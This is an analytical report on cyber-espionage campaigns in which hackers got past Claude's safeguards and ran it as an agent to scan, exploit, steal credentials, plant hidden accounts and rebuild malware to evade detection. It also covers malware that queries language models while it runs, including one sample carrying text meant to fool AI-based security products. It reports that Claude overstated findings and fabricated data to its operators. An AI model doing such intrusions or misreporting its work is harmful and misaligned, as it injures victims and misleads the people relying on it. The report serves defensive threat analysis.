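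People built the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

Anthropic's report is unclear about how much of the coordination Claude did itself. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system that broke complex attacks into smaller tasks. The next describes Claude as carrying out specific technical actions while the framework's own logic tracked progress, moved the attack from phase to phase and combined the results. Under the first description, Claude would have planned much of each attack, while under the second, the group's programmers would have planned the sequence in advance and Claude would have filled in the steps. The campaign could have involved some of both.

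### The six phases

Anthropic divides each operation into six phases. Human operators did almost all the work in the first phase. To start the campaign, they chose the target organisations, entered them into the framework and persuaded Claude to take part.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked with very little guidance. It catalogued the targets' systems, looked at how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses, keeping separate records for several targets at once. In one of the successful break-ins, it also mapped the victim's internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Claude then reported what it had found, and according to Klein, a person reviewed the list before Claude began testing for weaknesses.

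The third phase was finding a flaw and confirming that an attacker could exploit it. In Anthropic's example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, researched it, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and produced a report. A person read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began exploring. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

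In the fourth phase, once inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials from the victim's systems, tried them on other systems there and worked out what each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether Claude could use them, particularly on sensitive systems.

According to Anthropic, Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. In one example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, found the accounts with the most privileges, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. A person then reviewed a summary and approved the final selection of data to steal. Claude worked for two to six hours, and the person worked for five to twenty minutes.

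In the sixth phase, Claude wrote up the operation. It had kept structured notes throughout, which let operators take over from each other or resume after a break of several days. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic does not report what those teams did or whether they used Claude.

Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per operation. In both examples with timings, Claude took consequential steps before the human review. It tested its exploit against a live target before the operator approved "exploitation", and it created a hidden account and downloaded data before the operator approved the final theft. The approvals were therefore looser controls than Anthropic's term for them, "authorization gates", suggests.

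It is also unclear why the group included the human approvals. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude exaggerated its access, and "that's what required the human review". Intelligence officers might also have wanted to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry no matter how reliable the software was. If so, the number of approvals reflects the group's caution as well as what Claude could do unaided.

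### What the 80–90% figure counts

Anthropic has given different accounts of what the figure measures. In its full report, it applies the figure to "tactical operations" and "tactical work", and estimates the human contribution at 10–20% of "total effort". In its shorter web summary, it applies the figure to the whole campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks, and said that people spent the remaining 10–20% directing Claude and reviewing its output.

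These are different quantities. The total effort behind the campaign would include the unknown amount of time skilled people spent building the framework, and any preparation the group did without Claude, which Anthropic could not have seen. The claim is most defensible when limited to the tasks in each attack once the framework was running.

Anthropic says it confirmed the figure by analysing the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, the framework sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. A person could not type that fast, so software must have been sending most of them. But the rate alone is not enough to tell which steps Claude chose and which the group's programmers had written into the framework. The rate is also less striking if the framework was attacking many targets at once, since three requests a second spread over 30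 targets would be one request per target every ten seconds.

Anthropic also observed that Claude read far more data than it wrote, and concluded that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. That is plausible, although any agent that reads long tool outputs would show a similar imbalance.

Anthropic presumably has better evidence than this, because it holds the prompts and could have sorted a sample by whether a person or the framework wrote each one. It has not published such a count, an error margin or a definition of a task.

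Even an exact count of actions would not measure their importance, so "90% of the work" does not mean that the group achieved ten times as much. An agent that tries one stolen password on 50 machines takes 50 times as many actions as a person who decides which company to attack. The same problem arises in programming. According to a guess in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. The analogy is imperfect, since writing a working exploit is skilled work and Claude did some of it.

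#### Time shares in the two examples

The timed examples allow a rough check. The table divides the human's time by the total time that Claude and the human spent.

| | Finding and exploiting a flaw | Extracting data from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Human time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Human share if both took their shortest time | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Human share if both took their longest time | 4.0% | 5.3% |
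| Lowest and highest possible human share | 0.8% and 14.3% | 1.4% and 14.3% |

If longer runs by Claude were followed by longer human reviews, people accounted for about 3–5% of the time, well below the 10–20% human share that Anthropic estimates for the campaign. The human share reaches that range only if the slowest reviews followed some of Claude's quickest runs. So Anthropic was probably counting something other than time, or including human work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets and checking doubtful results.

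Time spent is a poor measure of Claude's contribution, because its share would have been larger if it had taken twice as long to do the same work.

The examples are more useful for estimating how many operations one person could supervise. At these rates, an operator who only reviewed Claude's work could in principle supervise 19 to 31 such operations at once. This estimate ignores interruptions and reviews that fall due at the same time, but it is consistent with a campaign against about 30 targets. Klein told CyberScoop that operators could "scale themselves fairly dramatically" and that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

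Graham also gave the ten-person figure, as a preliminary estimate of a team managed by one operator. The estimate may not be independent of the 80–90% claim, because Graham cited that percentage to support it, and in a team of ten workers and one manager the workers would do about 91% of the labour. Anthropic has not described a comparison with a real team of hackers.

#### The correction of 14 November

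Anthropic first wrote in its web summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which lowered the claimed rate by a factor of hundreds. A note at the bottom of the page records the change, and the full report gives the lower rate.

The corrected speed is far faster than a person could type, so it still supports the argument that software was driving the campaign. But request speed was one of the few figures Anthropic gave as evidence of Claude's independence, and the company's most widely accessible account originally got it badly wrong.

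### Claude's false findings

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It presented credentials that did not work and described publicly available information as a critical discovery. Klein said that it sometimes claimed to have accessed an internal system when it had not. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check every claimed result.

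Anthropic has not published an error rate, which makes the rest of its account harder to judge. A person can test whether a password works in seconds, but can't verify four hours of network mapping in a ten-minute review. Either the operators let many errors through, which would have wasted some of Claude's later work, or they spent more time checking than the two examples show. A count of Claude's actions would also include those it took while pursuing its own mistakes, so some of the 80–90% of the work attributed to Claude may have achieved nothing.

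False findings also complicate the investigation. If Claude told its operators that it had broken into a company, Anthropic's records would contain that statement whether or not it was true. The output of the tools Claude used is better evidence, since it would include actual records if Claude had reached a real database. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions but doesn't say how, and no victim has been named.

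Klein told CyberScoop that the case was not fully automated, but Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described it as "fully automated" despite these errors and the repeated human approvals.

### What critics said, and Anthropic's replies

#### Missing evidence

Critics most often complained that nobody outside Anthropic could use or check its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it had no indicators of compromise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar criticisms. A hacking specialist who writes as djnn asked which tools the group had used, what it had taken, who was at risk and how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network. The Stack contrasted the report with one that did include indicators, Volexity's study of the phishing group UTA0388.

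Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers part of the criticism, since those partners could look for the group in their own systems, but independent researchers and organisations without such an agreement had no indicators to check against their own records.

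SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that disclosures of major incidents often come with technical indicators, third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies. It added that confirmation takes time because victims may need to finish investigating before they speak. This was a fair caution in November 2025, but it explains less well why Anthropic left out details it already had, such as the names of the common tools Claude ran.

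#### How much Claude added

Beaumont also argued that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees about the techniques. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, including network scanners and password crackers, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Anthropic argues that combining ordinary tools at this speed and scale is itself new.

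Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, agreed, arguing that automation leaves defenders less time to react and makes smaller organisations worth attacking. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, was less impressed. He said that many organisations still have weak passwords and machines they have not updated, and that attackers already get in with simple scripts.

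Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said the public still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. Conventional software can scan a network or try a list of passwords without a language model. Claude's distinctive contribution would be in work such as adapting an exploit to a particular target or judging which stolen files mattered. Anthropic describes Claude doing both, but it does not break down how much of the campaign was such work and how much was routine automation.

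#### The choice of an American model

Other critics wondered why Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have built something privately and avoided an American company's monitoring. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington.

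Graham said the hackers probably chose Claude because it codes well and can handle long tasks. That seems more likely than a deliberate signal, because the group tried to hide and other China-linked hackers had already used ChatGPT and Gemini despite similar monitoring. But Saade's point about the risk still holds, since Anthropic did catch them.

#### Anthropic's motives

A consultant known as Kostas T dismissed the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". In a political dispute over the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have something to gain from presenting Claude as powerful. In the report, it urges security teams to adopt AI for defence and describes how its own investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign.

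But AI developers also have a commercial interest in playing down what hackers get from their products. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks and that Claude had made things up, both of which reflect badly on its product. These mixed incentives are a reason to want outside evidence, but they do not show whether Anthropic might have overstated or understated what the hackers got from Claude.

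### Who else could run such a campaign

Anthropic concluded that the case probably reflects how hackers use other leading models too. It can see only how Claude is used, so it inferred this from what similar models can do. GTG-1002 itself may also have used other models.

Anthropic also concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen enough that less experienced and less well-funded groups could "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. The group's reliance on free tools supports this. But Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and according to Klein, the hardest part of the system was the framework that skilled people had to build. The case is good evidence that a capable group could use Claude to attack many more targets with the same staff, but much weaker evidence about what novices could do, because none took part.

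Some later writing overlooks this distinction. Based on Anthropic's account, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) treats GTG-1002 as settling whether AI works as a tool for cyber operations. Anthropic's September 2026 cases, including the French-speaking hacktivist, are more direct evidence about weaker attackers.

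## Two espionage operations Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic published its next threat report on 10 September 2026, covering activity it had disrupted since December 2025. It concluded that the method used in the GTG-1002 campaign, in which software coordinates Claude agents while people supervise, had spread to every type of hacker it investigated. Two of the cases involve espionage. Anthropic links the group behind one, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The group behind the other, GTG-10007, was a team of Chinese speakers that included two students, and its connection to any government is uncertain.

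The hackers in all the report's cyber cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Hackers may also have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. At least one criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed.

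### GTG-20006: targets and thefts

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that other firms call APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and UK governments have linked it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that ties GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, but gives no confidence level. It also says that one operator, a Russian speaker using the handle JackPoterz, has methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage. Microsoft (2026) separately attributes part of the activity, a campaign against hotel Wi-Fi, to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

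The group was mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit (the code engineers use to build on a product) for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered its design, parts list, reliance on particular suppliers and details of a product that was not yet public. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the hackers used Claude for this analysis, which is presumably how Anthropic knows about it. The information could help Russia copy the system, defeat it or disrupt its suppliers.

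GTG-20006 also stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It took over WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. It exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to access people's live video.

The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach travellers. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for their computers and phones. It also used information from the hotels' systems to pick out people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic does not report how many guests' devices the group infected.

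The largest theft by number of records was from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group took control of the authority's central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic treats this target as an exception to the group's focus on Ukraine and drones, and does not suggest a motive.

Anthropic counts more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They include ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" all of them, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The count also seems to leave out some that the group only scanned, since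 Anthropic mentions scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The mail thefts, drone thefts, hotel break-ins and North African intrusion add up to at least 11 breached organisations, or 15 if the categories don't overlap.

### What GTG-20006 left to its agents

The group built much of its automation from Claude Code "skills", which are written instructions for a recurring job. Some of the automated workflows registered web addresses, set up phishing servers, sent phishing emails and monitored for recipients who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mostly to refine the skills.

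People were more involved once the group was inside a victim's systems. Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines under the operator's direction, and Anthropic says a person made each targeting decision. After a break-in, scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. Claude also helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

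Anthropic estimated Claude's overall share of the work for GTG-1002, but not for this campaign. It also does not say how many people were involved or how long they worked. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check its statement that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

If the attribution to Midnight Blizzard is right, GTG-20006 already had access to skilled people, since Midnight Blizzard was running large espionage operations long before it could use AI agents. The agents probably extended its reach more than they improved its skill.

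In the most unusual automation, agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's own malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were supposed to repeat this until the products no longer flagged it. The group then put the new version on servers for use in live operations.

### Whether this shifts costs onto defenders

Security products rely partly on static detections, which recognise a malicious file by its contents, such as a known sequence of code. A security company can send each new detection to all its customers, and attackers then have to change their malware before using it against any of them. Anthropic argues that defenders used to make attackers' work harder in this way, and that AI has now "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

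How much attackers gain from rebuilding malware faster depends on how long defenders take to detect each version and how long attackers then take to replace it. If each step takes ten days, for example, the malware is usable half the time. If AI cuts the rebuild to one day, the malware is usable for ten days out of every eleven, or about 91% of the time. If defenders also use AI and cut detection to one day, the share falls back to half. But they would then have to deal with a new version every two days instead of every twenty, and check each time that the new detection does not block legitimate software.

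Those numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic does not report either delay for GTG-20006, how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, or how long each version went undetected. Its wording is also more cautious than "inverted" suggests. It says capable attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory", and that AI threatens defenders' ability to burden attackers "via static detections alone".

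Static detections were already sometimes easy to evade. Criminals have long used tools that automatically repackage malware so it no longer matches a known file. An AI agent can go further by rewriting whatever part of the program triggered the alarm. But many products also look for suspicious behaviour, and a program that steals browser passwords still has to read them. Investigators can also follow the attackers' servers and accounts, which do not change when the malware does. Microsoft published guidance on how to detect the hotel hackers even though it saw them revising their malware rapidly.

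The rebuilding also had little to do with the group's main method of gaining access, which Anthropic described as a kind of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process for cloud email and does not require malware on the victim's computer. Even before AI, a better malware signature would not have stopped it. Organisations can restrict that type of sign-in or watch for unfamiliar devices joining their accounts, and nothing in this case suggests that AI has made those measures useless.

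The case suggests that a new malware signature delays a group like GTG-20006 for less time than it once did. Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle the much larger question of whether defenders now bear more of the total burden.

### GTG-10007: intrusions, flaws and collected documents

GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations in sectors including education, retail, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as government agencies in several countries. Its members ran several projects at once with shared tools. They tried to break into working systems, surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, searched for software flaws, wrote malware and collected intelligence.

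Claude did engineering work for these projects and coordinated much of the activity. In what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", a lead agent split a job among many other agents working at the same time. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so the operators could stop and resume without explaining everything again.

Anthropic describes three cases in which the group obtained data or access. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It gained access to the production systems that run a retailer's business and showed that it could change them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

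#### The continuous search for zero-days

The group searched around the clock for zero-days, flaws unknown to a product's maker. Agents took apart a product's software, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product in the group's lab. If an attempt failed, they revised the code and tried again. The group added the exploits that worked to its private collection.

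The main target was a major security product that organisations install to detect intruders. The group found multiple previously unknown flaws in it and confirmed them in its lab. The same effort produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. One workflow focused on network appliances produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a single month.

Some of the dozen possible flaws may not be real, because agents can report flaws that don't exist, just as Claude reported passwords that did not work in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic does not say how many were confirmed by testing. Even so, confirmed flaws in a security product are a much more serious result than in the earlier case of UNC2814, which used Gemini to research router software. Google reported no working exploit from that research.

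The group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not report that any attempts succeeded or say whether anyone told the manufacturers about the flaws. If the manufacturers don't know, banning the group's accounts leaves its existing exploits as useful as before.

#### The thirteen collection agents

A separate set of thirteen agents ran on a schedule without human involvement. They downloaded material from sources including social media and public US military and government web pages, such as contract postings. The group's wider collection covered military doctrine, official publications, regional defence news and policy writing. Another program summarised and scored the documents and presented them in the style of intelligence reports, which then went to a portal for distribution.

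Most of this material was public, so collecting it is weak evidence of hacking. It is better evidence of what interested the operators or somebody they hoped to please. Anthropic describes the collection as "aligned with state intelligence priorities", but the same documents would also interest a defence analyst or a company that sells research.

### Whether GTG-10007 was working for a state

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a "sustained espionage operation" but does not say that a government directed or paid for it. In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "Chinese state-sponsored group."

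Anthropic placed the group GTG-10007 in Changsha. Two of its operators were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop at one point says the two students ran the search for zero-days, but Anthropic identifies them as only two of the operators and does not report who the others were or how many there were. That is a serious gap, because even one colleague with a government contract would change the assessment of the group's ties to the state.

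Anthropic's numbering of groups is a weak sign that it suspects a state connection for GTG-10007. Its September report calls GTG-1002 "GTG-10002", which puts it in the same series as GTG-10007. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, is in another series. The report's criminal groups and its hacktivist all have numbers in the 50000s, even those who speak Russian. But Anthropic does not explain the numbering, and a label would not be evidence of a state connection anyway.

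The targets are mixed evidence of whether the operators were spies or criminals. Spy agencies are commonly interested in foreign ministries' networks and American military doctrine, which a thief would find hard to turn into money. Yet Anthropic says that the operators concentrated their hands-on efforts "exclusively on domestic China victims". Chinese agencies do spy on people at home, but a school technology company's student records would interest a criminal at least as much. Criminals usually have more to fear from their own country's police, though, so a focus on domestic victims is odd for them too.

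The distinction between foreign and domestic work is also less clear than that phrase suggests, because the group retrieved citizens' records from the Southeast Asian agency. Both of Anthropic's statements could be true if an automated workflow collected the records without an operator taking over. In that case, the lack of hands-on work abroad would not mean that there were no foreign victims.

A government contract would explain the foreign reconnaissance and the intelligence digests. Chinese agencies buy such work from private companies, as the leaked I-Soon files show. But the group may not have had a customer yet. Some of the hackers described in the US indictment of March 2025 allegedly had none when they broke in. Students looking for work in offensive security would also have reason to collect exploits and build an impressive intelligence platform. Their work would then match state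 interests because they thought it would sell or might get them hired.

Another possible explanation is that the Chinese targets had given permission for the attacks. Security companies attack their clients' systems to test them, and one of the students had worked in that industry. But Anthropic calls the companies victims, and a normal test would not require copying students' personal data in bulk.

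On the published evidence, GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, whose work partly matched state interests. "State-linked" would imply a relationship with a government, and Anthropic has not published evidence of one. The most useful missing fact is who read the digests on the distribution portal. Anthropic may be able to find out, because its models processed the group's saved instructions, which could mention a client.

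### Sophistication as a clue to who is responsible

Anthropic concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. Whether that is right depends on how common sophisticated operations have become outside governments. Sophistication was a useful clue only because state hackers showed it much more often than others did. Criminals far outnumber state hackers, so the clue would lose much of its value if AI gave even a small proportion of criminals the same abilities.

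Anthropic's criminal and hacktivist cases suggest this is happening. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. The same person built a search engine to look up a political movement's supporters by name and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data.

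There is also some evidence from outside Anthropic. Securonix, a security company, describes a financially motivated operator who used an AI coding agent to build malware called Gryxa. If a victim deleted only the obvious components, other parts of the malware could restore them within minutes. Yet the operator seems to have had no previous experience as a developer, and the project's files record 35 failed installations that the agent helped to work through. An investigator who had only the finished malware could easily have assumed that the operator was more skilled.

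GTG-10007 is weaker support for Anthropic's conclusion than it first appears, because the students in the group may have been working for a state. If they were, the fact that they did work people used to associate with states would show only that a government had hired students.

Sophistication was never a dependable clue to who was behind an attack. State hackers often use simple phishing, and governments without skilled hackers have been able to buy spyware. Martin quotes David Agranovich, a Google security specialist and former US National Security Council official, who compares AI to the commercial spyware industry, which had already sold advanced tools to customers who could not have built them.

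Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, describes AI as taking over the labour that used to set state-backed teams apart. The number of tools and victims in a campaign may therefore reveal less than before about who ran it. An entirely new method of attack could still be informative, because these cases do not show AI giving one to an amateur.

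Anthropic still uses technical evidence for attribution. It cites tradecraft, the characteristic way a group works, in linking GTG-20006 to Russia. A group's habits can identify it even if many others are equally skilled. An AI developer also has its account records. Anthropic's warning therefore applies most to investigators who can see only the intrusion.

Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes state hackers from others better than sophistication does. GTG-20006's intent was fairly clear because it repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone technology. GTG-10007's intent was not clear, and its targets are the main reason it is hard to tell whether the group is a state operation.

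In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also questioned whether a hacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose. That is a different question from whom the hacker works for.

### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic also argues that an operation's autonomy and the harm it does are "separate axes". The two espionage operations support this, because the activities in them that needed the least human attention were not consistently the most damaging.

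| Activity | Human role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007's document collection | None once scheduled | Digests of mostly public material |
| GTG-20006's cloud-storage theft | None once scheduled | Continued copying from victims' accounts; amount not given |
| GTG-10007's search for flaws | Built the workflows and used the results | Confirmed zero-days in a security product; more than a dozen possible ones in appliances |
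| GTG-10007's intrusions in China | Took part directly, with Claude's help | Student data; the ability to alter a retailer's systems |
| GTG-20006's network intrusions | Chose targets and directed Claude | Identity records and other sensitive data |

Two of these activities ran on a schedule with no human involvement, but one mostly gathered public documents while the other copied victims' private files. They differed in harm because the agents had access to different data. GTG-20006's agents used access that the group had already stolen.

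Autonomy can still increase total harm by increasing the number of victims. Anthropic acknowledges that autonomy multiplies an operation's speed and scale, and that when attacks take less effort, targets that were not previously worth attacking become worthwhile. In one attack by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of credentials from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. A person could have stolen the same kind of credentials, but probably from fewer companies in that time.

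Developers who monitor mainly for agents running unattended might flag GTG-10007's document collectors but miss a person carefully directing Claude through a ministry's email. If they consider only the damage from each theft, they could overlook an operation that does a little harm to thousands of people.

Anthropic says that a human directed every step of several of the most serious compromises, but outsiders cannot test this claim because it neither identifies those compromises nor publishes a measure of severity. It rates the influence operations in the same report on a six-category scale of how widely their content spread, but gives the hacking cases no comparable rating. Any such rating would have to compare very different losses. The North African theft exposed more than 300,000 identity records, but a single parts list for a Ukrainian drone could do more damage in a war.

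## Evidence from malware and breached networks

Anthropic could describe GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 because both groups used Claude. Investigators who examine malware or a victim's network can find AI use whichever model the hackers chose. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a China-nexus group called UNC6508 broke into US medical facilities and hosted its own model on cloud systems it had compromised. No AI developer could have read the group's prompts or banned its account. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another Chinese espionage group used software that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Each developer could have seen only part of that group's work.

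Malware and victims' networks can also show what an attack did, which account records often don't. An analyst can run a recovered program to see how it behaves, and a breached company's logs may show what the intruders took. This evidence reveals less about how the hackers prepared. A finished program may not show whether its author asked a chatbot for help, and logs seldom show whether a person or an AI agent chose the next step. Investigators sometimes learn more because hackers leave one of their own servers open to the internet, but those cases may overrepresent careless groups.

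Most of the findings below come from Google. It owns Mandiant, a company that investigates network breaches, so it can study attacks that used other companies' models.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware that calls a model carries a written request in place of some of the code that ordinary malware would contain. When it runs on the victim's machine, it sends the request to a model over the internet and runs the code or commands it receives in reply.

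This gives security products less fixed code to recognise, but it has drawbacks for the hackers. The malware needs a connection to the model, and a wrong answer from the model can break the malware. The company hosting the model can cut the malware off by cancelling its API key. Anyone who recovers the program can usually also read its request to the model and learn what the hackers wanted.

#### PROMPTSTEAL

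In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a group it calls "Russian government-backed", was using malware against Ukraine. Google named the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported it as LAMEHUG. The malware posed as an image generation program while it prompted a model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers' server.

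The model was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so Alibaba would probably have seen none of the requests. Hugging Face could have seen them, but perhaps only under other customers' names, because Google thinks the hackers were probably using stolen keys.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Google does not report how many computers it infected or which documents the hackers obtained. The model's contribution was probably modest, because the hackers had written the requests in advance and a competent programmer could have written commands for such routine tasks. The case is good evidence that a state group would rely on a model during a real operation, but not that doing so worked better than using ordinary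 malware. APT28 apparently thought the idea worth pursuing, since Google later found revised versions of the malware.

#### PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google also found in June 2025, prompted Gemini to rewrite its own code. One version was supposed to do this every hour so that security products would not recognise it. Google considers the malware experimental. Its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in some of the code, and it could not yet compromise a device or network. Google did not link it to a particular group, but thought its file names were typical of those used by criminals trying to reach a wide range of people.

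In November 2025, Google listed five malicious programs as evidence that hackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It had seen three of them used in operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to get past AI-based security products, but Google does not describe it as calling a model itself. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' access tokens and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. PROMPTSTEAL was the only one of the five that Google linked to a government.

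HONESTCUE, malware that appeared in September 2025, sent Gemini prompts for code that would download and start a second piece of malware. Google found many slightly different samples, which a single user had submitted to VirusTotal, possibly to test whether antivirus products caught them. Google concluded that one person or a small group with modest skills was probably trying out an idea. It did not connect HONESTCUE to any known group or report any victims.

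HONESTCUE shows what account monitoring can miss. Google points out that the malware's request was not malicious in itself, since legitimate programs also download and start other programs, for instance to install updates. An AI developer who saw only the request would have had little reason to block it. Analysts could recognise its purpose because they had the malware that sent it.

#### PROMPTSPY

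The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Early reports described how it used Gemini to keep itself open on the phone. Google then found that its design was more general. The malware sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap at a certain point, and the malware carries it out.

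PROMPTSPY is closer to an agent than the other three programs, which request code for a job the author chose in advance. Its operators can supply the goal separately, so Google believes they meant to use it for several kinds of task. Google describes PROMPTSPY as part of a shift toward "autonomous attack orchestration", but bases this on how the malware works, because it does not report any infections. Google also does not claim that PROMPTSPY is linked to a state. It disabled the associated assets and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

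| Malware | Model called | Use against real victims | State link claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Yes, in Ukraine | Russia (APT28) |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | No, experimental | None; possibly criminal |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | None reported; probably a proof of concept | None |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | None reported | None |

Three of the four queried Gemini. Google may be better placed to notice and investigate malware that uses its own model, so this doesn't mean that malware authors prefer Gemini.

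### Inferring AI use from finished code

Hackers can also use a model to write malware that does not contact one itself, so analysts have to infer the model's role from the code. In May 2026 Google described two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from "Russia-nexus" activity against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained a lot of harmless filler code that disguised the malicious parts. Comments in CANFAIL labelled unused blocks of code, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. A person trying to hide malicious code would be unlikely to label the filler, so the hackers had probably used a model's answer without editing it.

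#### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes hackers developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals were planning a mass attack through a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computer systems from a web browser. The exploit bypassed the second step of the login, but an attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's maker on the flaw and said that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use", a claim The Next Web repeated without the "may".

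Google did not have the hackers' prompts and did not think they had used Gemini. It based its conclusion largely on the style of the exploit, which had long tutorial-like explanations, a neat, textbook-like layout and an invented severity score. Google also considered the type of flaw, an exception the tool's programmers had written that contradicted their own login rule. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, whereas a language model can detect that one part of the code contradicts another.

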